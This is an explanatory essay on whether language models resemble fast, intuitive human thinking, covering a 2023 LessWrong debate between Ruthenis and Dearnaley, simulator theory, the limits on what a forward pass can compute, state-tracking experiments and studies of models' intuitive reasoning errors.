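# Fast and slow human thinking in language models, and the roles of scaffolding and long context

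## Fast and slow thinking, how language models work, and the conjecture of 2023

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, and people use it to recognise a face or finish a familiar phrase. They use System 2, which is slow and effortful, to multiply large numbers or check an argument. Large language models are programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on enormous amounts of mostly human writing. This raises the question of which kind of thinking they pick up from that writing.

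One answer came in a comment on Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and human reasoning. The commenter, almost certainly the AI researcher Roger Dearnaley, guessed that models might turn out to be good mainly at approximating System 1. People would then have to build extra software around the model to imitate System 2 over long periods, or would at least save a lot of money by doing so. How much of that software they needed would depend on how well models handle very long texts, and on whether engineers could fix a few weaknesses that come from how models are built.

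### Two kinds of thinking

Suppose a patch of lilies on a lake doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake after 48 days. After how many days did it cover half? The answer is 47, because the patch doubled on the last day, but the number that first comes to mind is 24, half of 48. Shane Frederick (2005) included this problem in a three-question test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In all three questions, a wrong answer comes quickly to mind, and a little thought is enough to see that it is wrong.

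On the usual account, System 1 produces the answer 24, and a person gets to 47 by distrusting that answer and engaging System 2. Keith Stanovich and Richard West coined the two labels, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. In popular use, System 1 is supposed to be fast, unconscious, effortless and prone to error, while System 2 is supposed to be slow, conscious, laborious and logical.

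Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, cut the bundle down. They define the slow kind of thinking by its demand on working memory, the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it, and by mental simulation, the ability to think through an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. The fast kind runs by itself and makes little demand on working memory. Speed, consciousness and accuracy are then only typical companions of the two kinds, and can come apart from them. (Evans and Stanovich also prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 *processes*, because "system" suggests two separate pieces of machinery in the head.)

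The lily problem fits this definition well. A person has to keep two facts in mind (full on day 48, doubling daily), imagine the lake a day earlier and work out how much of it the lilies cover to get 47, whereas they only have to halve 48 to get 24.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued against the whole division in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They argued that if there were two types of process, the features attributed to each type should occur together, and there is little evidence that they do. A practised typist hits the keys on purpose and can stop at will, which resembles System 2, but uses hardly any attention and doesn't know which finger goes where, which resembles System 1. If several features vary independently, they can combine in many ways, and there is no good reason to pick out two of those combinations.

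Gordon Pennycook and colleagues defended dual-process theory the same year in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018). They replied that serious dual-process theorists had already given up the claim that the features go together. These theorists defend a narrower distinction based on working memory and autonomy, and the typist is not a counterexample to it. This reply seems right, but someone who adopts the narrower definition can no longer infer which kind of thinking produced an answer from its speed or from its being wrong.

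Wim De Neys, one of the defenders, has himself supplied the best reason to take that drawback seriously. In Bence Bago and De Neys's *Fast Logic?* (2017), people answered reasoning problems twice. They gave the first answer against a tight deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little working memory free. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Most of those who were right the second time had also been right the first time, so the familiar story, in which deliberation corrects a wrong intuition, describes only a minority of the correct answers. Plenty of people do make the tempting error, and some never correct it, but someone who has worked with exponential growth may see immediately that the answer is 47.

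So we can't conclude that a model works like System 1 because it answers 24, or that it deliberates because it answers 47. To find out, we have to look at what the model does between the question and the answer.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen or more. At the top it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of which one comes next. One run through the layers is a forward pass. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole reply is the result of many such rounds, and the probability of a text of *n* tokens is the product of the separate predictions:

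P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Inside the layers, an operation called attention lets the model use earlier tokens. For each position in the text the model computes three lists of numbers, which engineers call a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current position with the key of each earlier position (and its own) to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols, with *d* for the length of the lists, the weight that position *i* puts on position *j* is

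exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

If a text ends "…covers the lake on day 48, so it covered half the lake on day", the model needs information from "48" and from the earlier word "doubles" to predict the next token well. Attention brings that information to the last position. Each layer runs many attention operations in parallel, and the model learns in training which tokens to draw on.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including those it has written. In ordinary use the model's internal settings (its weights) stay fixed, so a model on its own retains nothing from its earlier work except what is in the window. This makes the window the nearest thing it has to working memory, but the comparison is loose. A person can keep only a handful of items active, while commercial models already offered windows of about 100,000 tokens in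 2023. Unlike a model on its own, a person also forms lasting memories while working.

Developers begin by training a base model, which only predicts text. They show it a passage, compare its predictions with the actual next token, and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. This reduces the average of −log P(actual next token) over the training text. The procedure doesn't reward answers for being true or helpful. Given the lily problem, a base model may answer it or may add more quiz questions, because quiz questions on the web often come in lists. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings.

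A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software around a model. It controls what the model sees, calls it repeatedly, and gives it tools or stored notes. The best-known scaffold of 2023 was AutoGPT, an open-source program that had a model break a goal into tasks, work on them one after another, and comment on its own results in a loop.

Writers disagree about how the two systems correspond to parts or kinds of language models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines", the reverse of Dearnaley's guess. His reasons are that they produce text one token at a time and can write out their reasoning. They are also slow. Roitman puts a typical decision by a language model at half a second to five seconds, against 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models that map an input to a decision in one or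 a few forward passes. He reserves the name "System 1" for these specialised models.

His book is a handbook for engineers, drafted, as he discloses, with help from language models. His usage is convenient for an engineer who must decide whether to call a cheap classifier or an expensive chatbot, but it is less convincing as psychology. A model reciting a nursery rhyme also works serially, token by token, and so does a person, but neither is deliberating. Evans and Stanovich's standard is whether the intermediate steps hold information that the later steps need. By that standard, a single forward pass, with its fixed number of layers, is the better candidate for System 1's counterpart, while a text in which the model writes down intermediate results and then uses them looks more like System 2. Which label suits a language model therefore depends on how someone uses it, and typical use has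 changed since 2023 because developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Models as simulators of writers

Ruthenis wrote his post to argue against optimism he saw among AI safety researchers. People fear AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full intellectual range of a human being) because they know that humans make plans, hide them and search for ways to carry them out. Language models had shown few signs of this, and some researchers concluded that the old fears were mistaken. Ruthenis argued that if a system responds to each situation with something like a sophisticated knee-jerk, it is not the kind of system people feared, and its good behaviour is hardly evidence about AGI. He did not use the term System 1, but he described something close to it.

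Dearnaley's first reply in the thread started from a different view, that language models are simulators. A writer who goes by Janus popularized this idea in a 2022 essay, *Simulators*. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts it with the speculation of early alignment researchers, who had to imagine the motives of future AI before there was any AI worth aligning. One example they imagined was an agent that pursues a built-in goal without further human intervention. A base model has no such goal in any obvious sense. It continues text, and to do this well it has to behave as the writer of that text would.

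The step from prediction to simulation is easier to see in a formula. Let *w* range over the kinds of writer who might have produced the text so far. Then the ideal prediction is

P(next token | text) = Σ P(w | text) × P(next token | text, w)

with the sum running over all *w*. The text so far narrows down who is writing, and each possible writer contributes a guess about what comes next. If the lily problem appears under the heading "Solutions" in a mathematics textbook, nearly all the probability should go to 47. If it appears in a transcript where somebody blurts out an answer, 24 deserves a good share. A model need not store anything that looks like a list of writers, but training pushes its predictions towards what such a calculation would give. In this sense, as Dearnaley put it in the thread, a base model simulates a distribution of human behaviour that depends on the context, where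 further training makes an assistant simulate much the same helpful character each time. He added that the method is not peculiar to people, since DeepMind had trained similar networks to simulate weather.

Violet Hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected some of the objections to this way of talking. Habryka called the core thesis of *Simulators* wrong. Turner credited the essay with exposing a failure of earlier speculation, but thought that talk of models "simulating stuff" often gives a false sense of understanding. Turner's complaint has some force here, because the formula above describes the best possible predictions but not the internal steps by which a real network approaches them.

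Another participant in the thread under Ruthenis's post made the related point that predicting something can be much harder than generating it. A process may have only a few hidden states, yet an observer who sees only its output may need infinitely many states to predict it as well as possible, because the observer has to track the probability of each hidden state. A network that predicts people's text may therefore be built quite unlike a person, and it can be far better at predicting such text than any person is. Dearnaley agreed but didn't think it mattered much. He said that an enormous model trained only on the writing of people with an IQ below 80 would simulate such people with superhuman accuracy, but that this accuracy would not make the simulated people any cleverer.

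Dearnaley did not explain why a simulator of writers should be good mainly at System 1, but one plausible argument is that text records the results of thinking and leaves out most of the thinking. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and someone who writes "47 days" may have spent ten seconds on a check that never reached the page. The model has one forward pass to match each next word, whether the writer produced it without effort or after an hour of pencil work that the text leaves out. If this argument is right, the imitation should get worse at the points where human authors stopped to think, and improve when the model writes out the missing steps itself.

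### Ruthenis's objection

Ruthenis accepted that training shapes models into simulators, but his argument depended on their being only *approximate* simulators. He did not believe that training on prediction, at any scale, would lead a model to infer the algorithms that make human intelligence general and build them into its own processing. If asked to play a genius, he argued, such a model would produce text that resembles a genius's but would not match the genius's performance "in the ways that matter".

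The objection becomes more concrete elsewhere in the thread, where Ruthenis argued with someone who sees the brain as a universal learning machine that gains new abilities with scale and needs no special architecture. He asked what such a machine learns when a child finally understands addition, since it surely does not just memorise more sums. The other person replied that most people do memorise a small table of single-digit sums, and combine it with a short step-by-step procedure that works for numbers of any length.

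In this example, the table roughly corresponds to System 1 and the procedure to System 2. A learner who has only stored sums, or some smooth approximation to them, can do very well on short examples and fail on long ones, while a learner who has the procedure can keep going until the paper runs out. Ruthenis was betting that prediction training gives models a very large and flexible version of the table, but never the procedure for general intelligence.

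When others pressed him, Ruthenis said that this was a bet. He wrote that neither side can settle the matter by looking inside language models until someone has an actual AGI to study or a formal theory of how one would think. The objection is weak where it moves from "training rewards only good prediction" to "training yields only surface approximation". If a compact algorithm is the best way to predict some kind of text, training pushes the network towards that algorithm, provided that the network can represent it and the training procedure can find it. Experiments would have to show how often this happens, and the answer may differ from one skill to another. Ruthenis said he would change his mind if, in a test, a model derived new mathematics on its own in the middle of a larger software project.

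He also acknowledged that "particularly clever" arrangements in which a model writes out a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer, might get past the limit. He expected these to need so much computing power that researchers would reach AGI by changing the architecture first, though he was not strongly confident of it. His opponent on the learning machine, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, also thought something was missing. The opponent believed that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, matched or beat the language areas of a human brain but was weak at planning because it lacked the components that brains use for search. He expected engineers to add them soon.

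### The conjecture and its parts

Dearnaley's answer to the objection contains the conjecture. He began by saying that he was not sure either way. He would not be astonished if a large enough model could simulate people with an IQ of about 100 to 120 so well that a cheap and plentiful supply of them would transform the world. But he also would not be astonished if models turned out to be "primarily good for an approximation of human System 1 thinking". The sentence then runs on through several claims, which are easier to judge apart:

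1. Large models approximate human System 1 thinking well, and this is mainly what they are good for.
2. To simulate human System 2 thinking well "over significant periods", a model needs scaffolding, or at least the job is much cheaper with it.
3. How far this holds depends on how future models behave at very long context lengths.
4. It also depends on whether engineers can fix a few blind spots that come from the architecture. Dearnaley was optimistic that they could, and called it unproven.

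Dearnaley set out two possibilities and did not choose between them, so reading the conjecture as a forecast overstates it. The attribution to him rests on the content of the thread. The commenter describes his own plan for an AI researcher in the sciences that would work on learning human values and would have a "basin of attraction", meaning that a partly aligned system would correct itself towards full alignment. Dearnaley has published posts called *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* and *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, and in March 2026 he was still writing about experimental evidence for simulator theory. This is strong circumstantial evidence that he wrote the comment, but not proof. Ruthenis published his post on 15 December 2023, and the comment followed some time before 9 May 2024, so "the conjecture of 2023" is the right date for the debate,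 though the comment itself may date from 2024.

The claim about scaffolding could mean that models need it to deliberate well for a long time, or only that it reduces the computation required. A single model that deliberates well for a long time without scaffolding would refute the first claim, but testing the second requires comparing how much computation each approach uses. One reason to expect scaffolding to use less is that ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens takes roughly n²/2 comparisons in each attention operation. A text a hundred times as long takes about ten thousand times as many. A scaffold that stores notes elsewhere and shows the model only the relevant ones avoids many of these comparisons, but it may leave out something the model needs.

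Whether the evidence supports the conjecture also depends on what counts as scaffolding. In the same exchange, Ruthenis treated chain-of-thought arrangements as something people add to a model from outside, like a loop or a memory. That was reasonable in 2023, when users often got step-by-step reasoning by asking for it in the prompt. But if training produces the habit, the written steps belong to the model. Their success largely confirms the conjecture if they are counted as scaffolding, but is evidence against it if they are counted as part of the model. It is sensible to use "scaffolding" only for software outside the model and to ask separately how much the written steps contribute.

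"Significant periods" is also vague. A person needs seconds for the lily problem, an hour for a crossword and months for a research project, so the conjecture could be false for the crossword but true for the project.

Ruthenis agreed that a clever enough scaffold could supply what was missing. He doubted that anyone would find it soon, because designing it would require understanding how intelligence works, and the obvious attempt, AutoGPT, had clearly not been enough. Dearnaley thought this too gloomy. He said people were already getting good results from scaffolded agents over short chains of thought, and the main trouble was that the models were too inconsistent to keep going for long. Arithmetic supports his point about consistency. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a hundred-step chain about 37% of the time. Better models help, as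 do scaffolds that catch errors, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which of the two caused an improvement.

A model that can use everything in a very long context window has less need of outside notes. Dearnaley raised this point against his own idea. He observed that a program that searches a document store and pastes passages into the window duplicates the job of long-term memory, when the model already has a kind of memory in its context. Ruthenis wrote that he had worried a little that longer windows would make models dangerous, but windows of 100,000 tokens had arrived and "that didn't do anything". He said the models still drifted off target and made things up. This was an impression of one year's models, and it did not distinguish how much text fits into a window from how well the model uses that text, as later researchers had to do.

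The blind spots are failures that more data of the same kind may not fix. For example, a model that receives a word as a single token has no direct access to its letters. A failure like this at one step can ruin a long piece of reasoning, but a scaffold can often avoid it by using an ordinary program for that step.

Even if the conjecture were right about the bare model, it would not limit what people can build from one. Another commenter in the thread thought it about 15% likely that AI would be able to automate research and development while still being unable to do any serious goal-directed reasoning within a forward pass. Such a system would do that reasoning in written language, which the commenter welcomed because people could then read its plans.

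### Doing the job and being like a person

The verb "simulating" in Dearnaley's sentence allows two tests. The first is whether a model does the job that human thinking does, such as solving a problem, finishing a proof or delivering working software. The second is human-likeness, which is whether the model does the job as a human would, making the same errors and having trouble where people have trouble.

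In the lily problem, a model that always answers 47 does the job perfectly but simulates the public poorly, because many people say 24 and a good simulation would say 24 about as often as they do. Dearnaley made a similar distinction when he wrote that simulated people make human-like mistakes where the simulation is accurate, and strange mistakes that look stupid to us where it is inaccurate. The human-like mistakes count in the model's favour on the test of human-likeness, but both kinds count against it on the test of doing the job.

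Ruthenis cared about performance, because a machine that can outplan humanity is dangerous no matter how inhuman its methods are. But a psychologist who wants to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs the model to make human errors, so one that reasons too well would be no use for this.

Scaffolding can also improve a model's performance while making its thinking less like a person's. A model with a calculator will multiply six-digit numbers without error, but it does so less like a person, who needs System 2 and usually a sheet of paper.

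## What a model can work out before it writes a word

A person who finds a question hard can think for longer before speaking, but a language model can't do this within a forward pass. If someone asks for only the answer, a standard model with 80 layers runs through all 80 layers once before it answers, whether the question is the lily problem, the capital of France, or who wins a difficult chess position. It can't run through them again without writing something first.

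This limit is the best architectural reason to compare a forward pass to System 1. The strength of that reason depends on how much a model can do in those layers.

### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a crude measure, because each layer consists of many smaller operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the elementary operations that have to happen one after another. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a machine that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, finishes in ten rounds. Only the rounds count towards the depth. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, they found that the longest chain of operations in a forward pass has at most

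11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to this bound, and at the model's maximum length the total is 11,662. The model does billions of multiplications for each token, but nearly all of them happen side by side.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a general formula for standard models, with slightly different rules about what counts as one step. If a model has *L* layers and represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, its depth on a text of *S* tokens is roughly

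L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the lists adds only four steps per layer. Nothing in the formula depends on how hard the question is.

Developers of open models have added depth slowly in recent years, and have had their models write more before answering instead. Less is public about closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. (Some reporting suggests that Astra sends each token through some of its layers repeatedly, which is a way of adding depth without adding layers.)

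### What carries over from one token to the next

A model keeps internal state from one token to the next. People sometimes say that it starts afresh each time with only the text to go on, which is wrong but has some truth behind it.

Picture a grid in which each column is a token and each row is a layer. A model fills in the cell for token *i* at layer *k* from the cells one row below, in that column and in all the columns to its left:

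h(i, k) = Fₖ( h(1, k−1), …, h(i, k−1) )

Here *h* is the list of numbers in a cell and *Fₖ* is whatever layer *k* computes, including attention. When the model moves on to the next token, the columns to the left remain available, and the software normally stores their keys and values to avoid recomputing them. The model can therefore use what it computed at earlier tokens, not just the tokens themselves.

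Training adjusts a model's computations at early tokens to improve its predictions of later tokens as well as the next one. Suppose a text begins "What is 84 × 53? Answer with" and continues "one number". The model doesn't need the product to predict those two words, but it may already be working on the product while it reads "Answer" and "with". Part of the work may then be done by the time it has to give the number.

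Each step of computation in the grid moves up a layer, whether it stays at the same token or moves to a later one. If a model reaches a result at layer 60 of one token, it can use that result at layer 61 of the next token, but not at layers 1 to 60. A longer text lets the model work on more things at once, but no chain of computation inside the grid can have more steps than the model has layers.

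Information at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through a written token, which enters at the bottom row of a new column, where all the layers can work on it. Little information gets through this way, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, whereas each cell in the grid holds thousands of numbers. So the common claim is partly true, because a model can't put an unfinished computation from the top layer through all the layers again unless it writes some of it down.

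### What a fixed number of layers rules out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a formal version of this limit. The proof covers transformers (the type of network described so far) with "log precision", which means that the number of binary digits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Every problem that such a network can solve in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰.

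TC⁰ contains the problems that a very large number of simple parts can solve in a fixed number of rounds. The parts are threshold gates, each of which receives any number of ones and zeros and checks whether at least (or at most) some fixed number of them are ones. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it for every length of input, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the length and the longest chain of gates from input to output staying below the same limit for all lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal also required the circuits for different lengths to follow a common pattern that a simple program can generate.

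Threshold gates are good at counting and voting, and they can do arithmetic. But many problems seem to need more sequential steps as the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of solving systems of linear equations. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. If they are right, no log-precision transformer can solve such systems exactly at every size in one pass.

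The assumption about precision has turned out not to matter much, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond what is practical. Two other qualifications matter more. The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so a network may still solve the same problem on every input it will ever receive. It also applies only to a single pass, and no longer holds once a model can read its own output.

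Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once only because its computation at each token doesn't depend on the top layer's result at the token before. They speculated that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) supports this by showing that two newer designs, S4 and Mamba, had the same limitation as transformers on a tracking task. A recurrent network, an older design that passes its state directly from each token to the next, learned the task for arbitrarily long sequences with a single layer. Recurrent networks are slower to train because they have to process the tokens in order.

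### A ball under five cups

A version of that tracking task shows where the limit comes from. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups, then makes *n* swaps, each between two cups. The model has to say which cup the ball ends up under.

A person watching the swaps needs to remember only where the ball is. Suppose it starts in place 1, and the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 5, and 3 with 4. The ball goes to place 2, then to 4, stays there during the third swap, and ends in place 3. This method takes one step per swap, so a network with 32 or 80 layers that used one layer per swap would run out after 32 or 80 swaps.

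A machine that can do many things at once has a faster method. It groups the swaps into pairs and works out what each pair does before it knows where the ball is. Since the ball might be anywhere when the second pair begins, the machine has to work out the result for all five places:

| Starting place | After swaps 1 and 2 | After swaps 3 and 4 alone | After all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
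| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Swaps 1 and 2 take a ball from place 1 to place 4, and swaps 3 and 4 take a ball from place 4 to place 3, so all four together take a ball from place 1 to place 3. The machine covers four swaps in two rounds. A third round would combine two tables like this one to cover eight swaps, and ten rounds are enough for 1,000. The machine does more work in total than the person, because it follows five possible balls instead of one.

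The number of rounds grows slowly, with the logarithm of *n*, but it has no upper limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers will fail at some length unless it uses a shortcut. With two cups, it can count the swaps, since the ball ends up under the other cup if the number is odd. Threshold gates can count in a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains why using group theory, the mathematics of combining operations such as swaps. Networks of fixed depth can track any "solvable" group, which breaks down into a series of simpler ones. The rearrangements of up to four items form solvable groups, but those of five items don't.

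With five cups, the problem therefore falls in a larger class called NC¹, where the depth of the circuit may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It is one of the hardest problems in that class. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ can be recast as tracking permutations of five objects. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. Most experts believe the two classes are different, but this too is unproved. If they are the same, some circuit of fixed depth can track the cups, although a network might still never learn it.

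*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares the cups problem to phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann". Each relation takes the reader from one person to another, roughly as a swap moves the ball.

### How far a few dozen layers go

It is easy to take this theory as proof that models can't reason without writing. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give good reason not to. They proved that a transformer can carry out the faster method, and that for a sequence of *n* moves

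4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough. This holds for the five cups and for every other problem where a machine with a fixed number of states reads its input once from left to right. If each swap takes up one token, the formula gives a 32-layer network 64 swaps and an 80-layer network 262,144. (The paper itself gives 107 and 440,000, which fit the formula only if one leaves out the rounding up.) Nobody is likely to watch a quarter of a million swaps, so for this problem the limit hardly matters in a large model.

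The same doubling trick can determine whether a route joins two points on a map of points and connections. A network can first find which points are one step apart, then combine pairs of those steps to find points up to two steps apart, then four, then eight. With 32 layers, this works on any map of up to 128 points. But it also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for a map of *n* points, which is about two million for 128 points. Following a chain of logical inferences from a premise to a conclusion is a similar task.

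A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks on sequences of rearrangements of five items. They used 100 million sequences and supplied the correct running result after every move. Then they measured the longest sequence that a network of each depth could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The results fit the line

depth = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

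quite closely, which means that following a sequence twice as long took about five more layers. By this line, a network of 24 layers manages a little over 300 moves. Making the network wider helped much less. At six layers, doubling the width added only about seven moves.

Blank tokens don't let a fixed-depth network solve problems outside TC⁰. Written reasoning steps can let it do so, but only if their number grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

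### What models manage in practice

General-purpose language models fail on much shorter sequences than these. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters sequences of just two rearrangements of five items and asked for the final arrangement. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 right, only slightly better than guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. When it wrote out its steps, it got 96 of 100.

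A much smaller model (0.8 billion parameters) was right in 296 of 299 cases with one rearrangement, but in only 2 of 299 with two. It could evidently read a rearrangement but couldn't combine it with another. The 27-billion-parameter model typically gave the latest rearrangement as if it were the answer.

The theory of TC⁰ can't explain this failure, because two moves need only nine layers by the formula above, and a model of this size has several times as many. Lee likewise warns that the theoretical bound doesn't establish why models make errors on short inputs. More likely, the model never learned to combine such rearrangements in one pass. Lee's test is a single company's work on an artificial task, and the models might do better with more familiar material.

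Experiments on planning have had similar results. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), networks had to plan several steps ahead within one forward pass. They got a training signal only when the whole hidden plan was right, and each network saw problems of only one length, so it couldn't start with easier ones. The networks learned to plan further ahead than earlier research had suggested, but did much worse than networks that Saparov and colleagues had trained on a graded series of problems. Even small networks trained this way planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly.

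Practice on gradually harder problems also helps large language models look ahead. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle about family relations. For its second step, the model has to choose between "Carol is Bob's mother" and "George is Bob's father", and it must look three steps ahead to see that only the fact about Carol leads to the answer. Training extended this lookahead but, as the title indicates, only up to a limit.

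A model can also fail to combine two facts it knows. To name the mother of a song's singer, for example, it must first identify the singer. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Llama 2 models reliably recalled this kind of linking item but often failed to use it for the second step. One possible reason is that information flows upward through the layers. If a model identifies the singer only in a late layer, and the layers that can look up her mother are lower down, it has the name too late to use it. Writing the name down would send it through those layers.

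How much a model works out in one pass depends on its depth, what it was trained on, and which of its layers do each part of the work.

### Where the comparison with System 1 breaks down

A forward pass resembles System 1 in that it is quick, uses a fixed amount of computation, and often fails on problems where a person would stop and work through the steps. But its strengths and weaknesses are quite different from those of human intuition.

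The most obvious difference is knowledge. No person is as well read as even the language models of 2022, and a forward pass can draw on all of that reading at once. People have fast expert intuitions only in the few fields they have spent years on. A model can complete a sentence about Finnish inheritance law and then one about a squid's nervous system without looking anything up, using the same number of steps for each token.

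Models also write fluently without any visible planning. A person who wants a clean, well-organised page usually drafts, rereads and revises it. A model can often write such a page with one forward pass per token, without revision or separate reasoning text. If models continue to grow, some may write at a first attempt what would take a team of good writers days. The page takes hundreds of passes, and each can use the words and internal results of earlier ones, so it is not the product of a single quick judgement. For a person, though, writing the same page would clearly be deliberate work.

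The comparison also fits badly with Evans and Stanovich's definition of fast thinking as making little demand on working memory, because one forward pass can use far more text than a person can keep in mind. A network that tracks cups by the faster method also computes intermediate results in its lower layers and uses them in higher ones. This is brief step-by-step reasoning, and it meets the standard for slow thinking even though the model writes nothing down.

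On other tasks, such as counting or attending to a word's spelling, a model's quick answers are worse than a person's. What people do without effort is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The same model may write a publishable paragraph on squid anatomy and then lose track of five items after two rearrangements, though most children could follow those rearrangements if the items were cups on a table.

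## How well models reproduce quick human judgements

A forward pass works quite differently from human intuition but can still give the same answers. The conjecture's first claim, that models approximate System 1 well, is partly a claim that it does. This can be tested with the many problems psychologists began collecting long before language models existed, on which people's quick answers go wrong in predictable ways. A model that approximates System 1 should get such problems right when people do and make the same mistakes about as often.

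### Intuitive errors that came and went

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They designed 150 new problems in the style of Frederick's three, because the models' training data probably included the originals and their answers. A third of the new problems were variants of the lily problem. The researchers sorted the answers into three types: correct answers, tempting errors (the kind each problem was meant to provoke) and everything else. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the smallest share of a model's answers that would have to change for its proportions of the three types to match people's.

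| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error | Distance from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 58% |

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the problems; GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". GPT-3-curie's correct answers were mostly accidental, because it tended to repeat the number that appeared most often in the question, and that number is the correct answer to one type of problem. Larger models understood the problems well enough to give the tempting wrong answers, and GPT-3-davinci-003 gave them far more often than people did. These errors nearly disappeared with ChatGPT.

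Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, examined davinci-003's errors. In one problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The model said the rice cooker costs $160, which is $200 minus $40, but the answer is $80. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase, so that plain subtraction was correct, the model got every problem of this type right. When they removed the doubling from the lily-type problems, it got 98% right. So the model could do the arithmetic, but it was answering an easier question than the one it had been given. Psychologists usually explain people's errors on these problems the same way.

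The study also included 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the assumption 72% of the time. Hagendorff and colleagues counted these errors only when the model correctly answered a separate question about the relevant fact, so ignorance doesn't explain them. ChatGPT-4 spotted the false assumption in 88% of the questions.

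ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning before it answered, so its success might have had little to do with quick thinking. To check, Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88%. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) reports that Kosinski took this as evidence that models may have better intuitions than people.

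ChatGPT may instead have picked up a trick in training, since these problems are famous, though Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained it on them specifically. A model can solve every doubling problem by subtracting one from the number of days, without understanding exponential growth. After seeing two solved examples, davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct on one type of problem, and after seeing seven, it went from 12% to 92% on the lily type. Even if ChatGPT did learn the trick in training, its quick answers would still resemble those of people who have met the problem before.

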